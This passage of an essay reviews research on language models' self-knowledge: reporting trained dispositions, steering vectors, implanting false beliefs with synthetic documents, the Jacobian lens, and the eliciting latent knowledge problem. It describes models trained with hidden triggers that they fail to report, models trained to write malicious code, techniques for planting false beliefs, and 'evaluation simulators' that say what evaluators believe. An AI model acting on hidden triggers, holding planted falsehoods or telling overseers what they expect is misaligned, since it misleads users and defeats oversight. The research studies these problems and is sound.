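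In another task, the models trained only on individual inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6. Afterwards they could often write a definition ("divide by three and round down") and run the function backwards. They were much worse at combining two functions. In a third task, they trained on single flips of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more probability to "0.8". Using only those probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

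The fine-tuned models probably learned the hidden fact during training, rather than memorising the examples and working out the answer when asked. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. That model did worse than the fine-tuned ones, and it did no better, or only slightly better, with 200 examples than with ten.

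This resembles redescription in its result but perhaps not in how it happens. Karmiloff-Smith's children recode a procedure after mastering it, whereas these models acquired the skill and the ability to describe it from the same training. The original model already had a representation of Paris with many uses, and linking the code to that representation was a good way to predict the distances. The link would also have given the model the city's name and food without further training. A child learning to count has no existing idea of numerical size to attach the routine to. The models' worst results fit this explanation. In one task they had to learn a mixture of two functions that had no name or code, and although they could say something about it, they often failed to identify the two functions.

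### One vector for the choice and the report

A trained network may also have a disposition, such as learner A's tendency to press left. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether language models can report dispositions that nobody has described to them. In the main experiment, as explained in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), models learned from examples to always choose the riskier of two options, though no example labelled an option as risky. When asked about themselves, the models called themselves risky.

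In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this with open models and two further dispositions. One model learned to write code with security holes. Others learned a game in which they had to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves. The researchers asked the models, for example, to rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100 or to say whether the code they write is secure. The answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

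Both groups fine-tuned their models with *adapters*, which leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. If x is the vector of activations entering a layer, the simplest kind of adapter adds

b (a · x)

to the layer's output, where a and b are vectors that training sets. The number a · x depends on the input, but the result always lies along b. So this adapter can only push the activations in one direction (or its opposite), harder for some inputs than for others. Bozoukov and colleagues got the figures above with an adapter of this kind in a single layer, and a much larger one did only slightly better on the secret words.

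Wang and colleagues used an adapter that adds up 64 such terms, so it could have pushed the activations in many directions. They recorded what it added on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all the additions lay along a single line. They then removed the adapter and added the same vector to the original model's activations for every input. For risk, this was enough to reproduce both the choices and the self-description. In a model trained to play safe, the ten words that lined up best with the vector included "lowering" and "cautious", but also "clarinet".

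They tentatively suggest that the original model already represents general concepts such as risk and uses them in many tasks. The vector would then strengthen one of these concepts, affecting both the model's gambling and its answers about itself.

Does the vector represent the disposition, or only produce it? Like A's weight w, the vector is the same on every input, so a probe has no variation to detect within a single model. But unlike w, which affects only which lever A presses, the vector also affects what the model tells people, so it looks more like a belief the model has about itself.

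However, a choice and a report can have a common cause without the report being about the choice. Someone in an anxious mood may cross the road to avoid a dog and also tell a friend "I'm a nervous person", without having noticed how they act around dogs. The vector could work like the mood. If it only made words about risk more likely, it would explain why a model answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, but it would not so easily explain a high number on a scale of 0 to 100. A vector that made the model play a reckless character would explain both answers.

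Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated. Adding the gambling vector made a model describe its code as insecure in only about a fifth of its answers. So these models don't seem to have a single state that records what they were trained to do, and the paper suggests they may adopt separate "personas".

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that fixed vectors can improve a model's mathematics about as much as retraining the whole model. This is a further reason for caution, because it is implausible that such a vector represents how to solve equations. The paper works on the assumption that a vector can only amplify what a network already contains, and its results fit that assumption without proving it.

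It therefore seems best to say that the vector produces the disposition, and to ask whether the resulting state represents anything about the model. One could test this by adding the gambling vector and asking the model about other people. If the model also described a famously careful investor as reckless, the vector would just be making it describe everything as risky. If only its description of itself changed, the state would be functioning as the model's belief about itself.

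Wang and colleagues also trained models to gamble only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Even a fixed vector could produce this conditional behaviour almost perfectly, apparently because parts of the original model already responded to the trigger. But the trained models did worse than the original model when asked whether they had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had got better reports of triggers from their own models, so this failure isn't universal, but it shows that a model can reliably act on a trained disposition without being able to report it.

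### How deeply a model believes what it has read

Those models learned from examples of what to do and then described the pattern. Models can also learn from descriptions and then act on them. A belief about plugs, unlike a rule for checking them, also helps someone who wants to make a saw safe, so a model that has acquired a belief should use it in tasks very different from those it was trained on.

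Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a language model 24 false beliefs, one at a time. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods. *Prompting* asserts the false fact in the model's instructions, as persuasively as possible. *Mechanistic editing* alters selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new fact. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook pages, set in an imaginary world where the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

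The researchers measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the fact when nobody had mentioned it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to program a smart oven, explain the safety rules of a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the belief survived pressure. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the false fact, or had another model argue against the belief for four turns. Third, they tested whether a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified statements of the fact as true.

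| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Keeps it under pressure | Often gives it up | Rarely | Yes, unless the fact is blatantly false |
| Looks true to an ordinary probe | Mostly | Not reliably | Mostly |

The prompted model's false facts passed the probe and guided its actions, but the model often dropped them when challenged. A researcher who relied on the probe would have credited the model with beliefs that a short argument could remove. The facts from synthetic documents held up much better. In a different model, designed to reason at length before answering, up to 1,200 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of critical reflection barely affected them.

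Models trained on blatant falsehoods ended up somewhere between believing and not believing them. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Schwitzgebel's account of belief, which allows for states in between, fits this case better than an account that requires a yes or no.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained a probe to separate false statements from true ones, each time testing it on a subject left out of the probe's training. The probe caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training ended and three of five about slightly earlier events. Its successes don't show that the model disbelieved those facts, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing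 surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

The first measure may slightly overstate how well the method works. Each set of documents was based on a description of the imaginary world that included some consequences of the false fact, so parts of the tests may have been closer to the training than they look. Still, some of the beliefs affected answers to distantly related questions. The false law of gravity, for instance, changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This makes sense because under an inverse-cube law, a small disturbance would send an orbiting planet spiralling inwards or outwards.

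### What a model is ready to put into words

Asking a model questions reveals only the answers it gives. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does.

The *Jacobian lens* calculates how much a small change to the activations at one layer would raise or lower the score of every word the model might produce, at that point in the text or later. It then averages these effects over a thousand varied texts. An activation may make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to one text, so the averaging helps identify the words it tends to make more likely in general. Given a new activation, the lens produces a ranked list of these words.

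When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But while it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the request nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the states that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of what the model represents lies outside this small set of states, which matches Karmiloff-Smith's claim that a system can represent much that it cannot report.

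The lens can also pick up trained dispositions. In a model that other training had disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". This is more informative than a fixed vector because it reveals a concept that is active while the model works. But that concept falls short of the belief "I was trained to write malicious code", since a model could represent trickery whenever it was about to trick someone without representing anything about what it generally does.

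Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these states affect behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding states undid most of the improvement. As with the six-year-olds and their blocks, what the model was prepared to say had begun to guide its behaviour.

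The lens is approximate. It covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because it reads activations, it can't detect an assumption in the weights that never changes the activations in a way the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues compare the states it finds to the "global workspace" that one theory of the brain uses to explain conscious access, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their earlier exchanges with Gurnee's team prompted some of the team's later work.

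### Knowledge that is hard to elicit and knowledge that is absent

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the answers to their questions. Getting a model to report something people can't check is harder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. Suppose an AI system predicts that a smiling face will appear on a security camera. It might predict this because a person will be standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera. People who see only the picture can't tell which, but the system's prediction may depend on the difference.

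ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes two ways an attempt to find out could fail. The system might have a state that differs between the two cases but that researchers haven't managed to locate or read. Or there might be no efficient way to find *any* procedure that separates the cases, even with perfect labels for situations of any complexity. ARC argues that "eliciting" would then be the wrong word, because in a deep sense the model doesn't "know" that it is tampering with the camera. ARC had no strong argument that this second failure can't happen, and no convincing example of it.

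One of ARC's test cases uses a quick check for whether an odd number n is prime. The check divides 2^(n−1) by n and tests whether the remainder is 1. Every odd prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 341 (11 × 31). A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and the check does not distinguish them.

But a program might check 341 by finding the remainder when 2^85 is divided by 341, which is 32, and then squaring twice to reach 2^340. Squaring 32 gives 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1, and squaring again leaves 1. If 341 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 340, so the 32 proves that 341 is not prime. The program computes the 32 but doesn't use it as evidence, and wrongly concludes that 341 is prime.

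Information can be elicited from a system even if the system doesn't use it. Someone who knows the theorem can read the information from the program's running state, which is useful to people who only want the answer.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, reports that the group's work on detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is now mostly "on the back burner", and that nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

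### What rewarding right answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding a model for right answers to many questions people can check can't guarantee that it will be honest about questions they can't check.

In their example, an engineer trains a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and rewards it when its verdict matches hers. If she is right about every piece of code in training, a model that reports its own judgement will give the same answers, and earn the same rewards, as a model that predicts hers. When both are later given code with a fault too subtle for her to notice, the first will call it faulty and the second will call it correct, but nothing in the training could have favoured the first. The CoinRun agent had the same problem, because in training "go to the coin" and "go right"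 always earned the same reward.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable. A model that firmly believes cakes bake at 450°F is therefore honest when it says so, even if the belief is false. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. An agent is *robustly capable* if it does as well as possible on its training objective under every change to its environment. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such agents.

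1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result is weaker than the title suggests. It shows only that success cannot be guaranteed, and it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between solutions that earn the same reward, whereas real training favours some over others. If judging code takes less machinery than judging code and also modelling the engineer, training might favour honesty, although for some questions the engineer's opinion could be easier to predict than the truth.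 Researchers could also base their feedback on both a model's answers and its activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a topic for later work. The Jacobian lens might help with this, as long as the model did not just learn to produce the lens readings that were rewarded.

Treutlein's models are mild evidence that a system can come to report what training built into it, since they named hidden cities without receiving feedback on such questions. But the researchers knew the answers, so a model that said what people would believe would also have answered "Paris", and the test can't distinguish it from a model that reported what it had learned.

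The proofs assume that the agent and its evaluators divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The first result also keeps Richens and Everitt's restriction to tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment. The theorems cover only questions about the values of variables, such as whether the code is correct, and not questions about what causes what.

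It is also unclear what an honest agent would be reporting. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs with a causal model, which they say the agent may have "either implicitly or explicitly". But Richens and Everitt's theorem shows only that an observer could work out such a model from the agent's policy. If the agent encodes the model without representing it, it has no internal judgment to report, and training it to answer questions would have to create one.

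Suppose we gave learner B an extra output for answering whether pressing a lever produces food, and rewarded correct answers. If pressing produced food in every box, training would fix the output at "yes". The answer would be true, but it would be another built-in response that, like A's weight, doesn't depend on what the learner observes.

If a timer released the food in half the boxes, at the same rate as the levers did in the others, no reward scheme could train B to answer correctly from its two averages. Training would first have to make B compare pressing with waiting, and that would give it a belief it did not have when we first asked.
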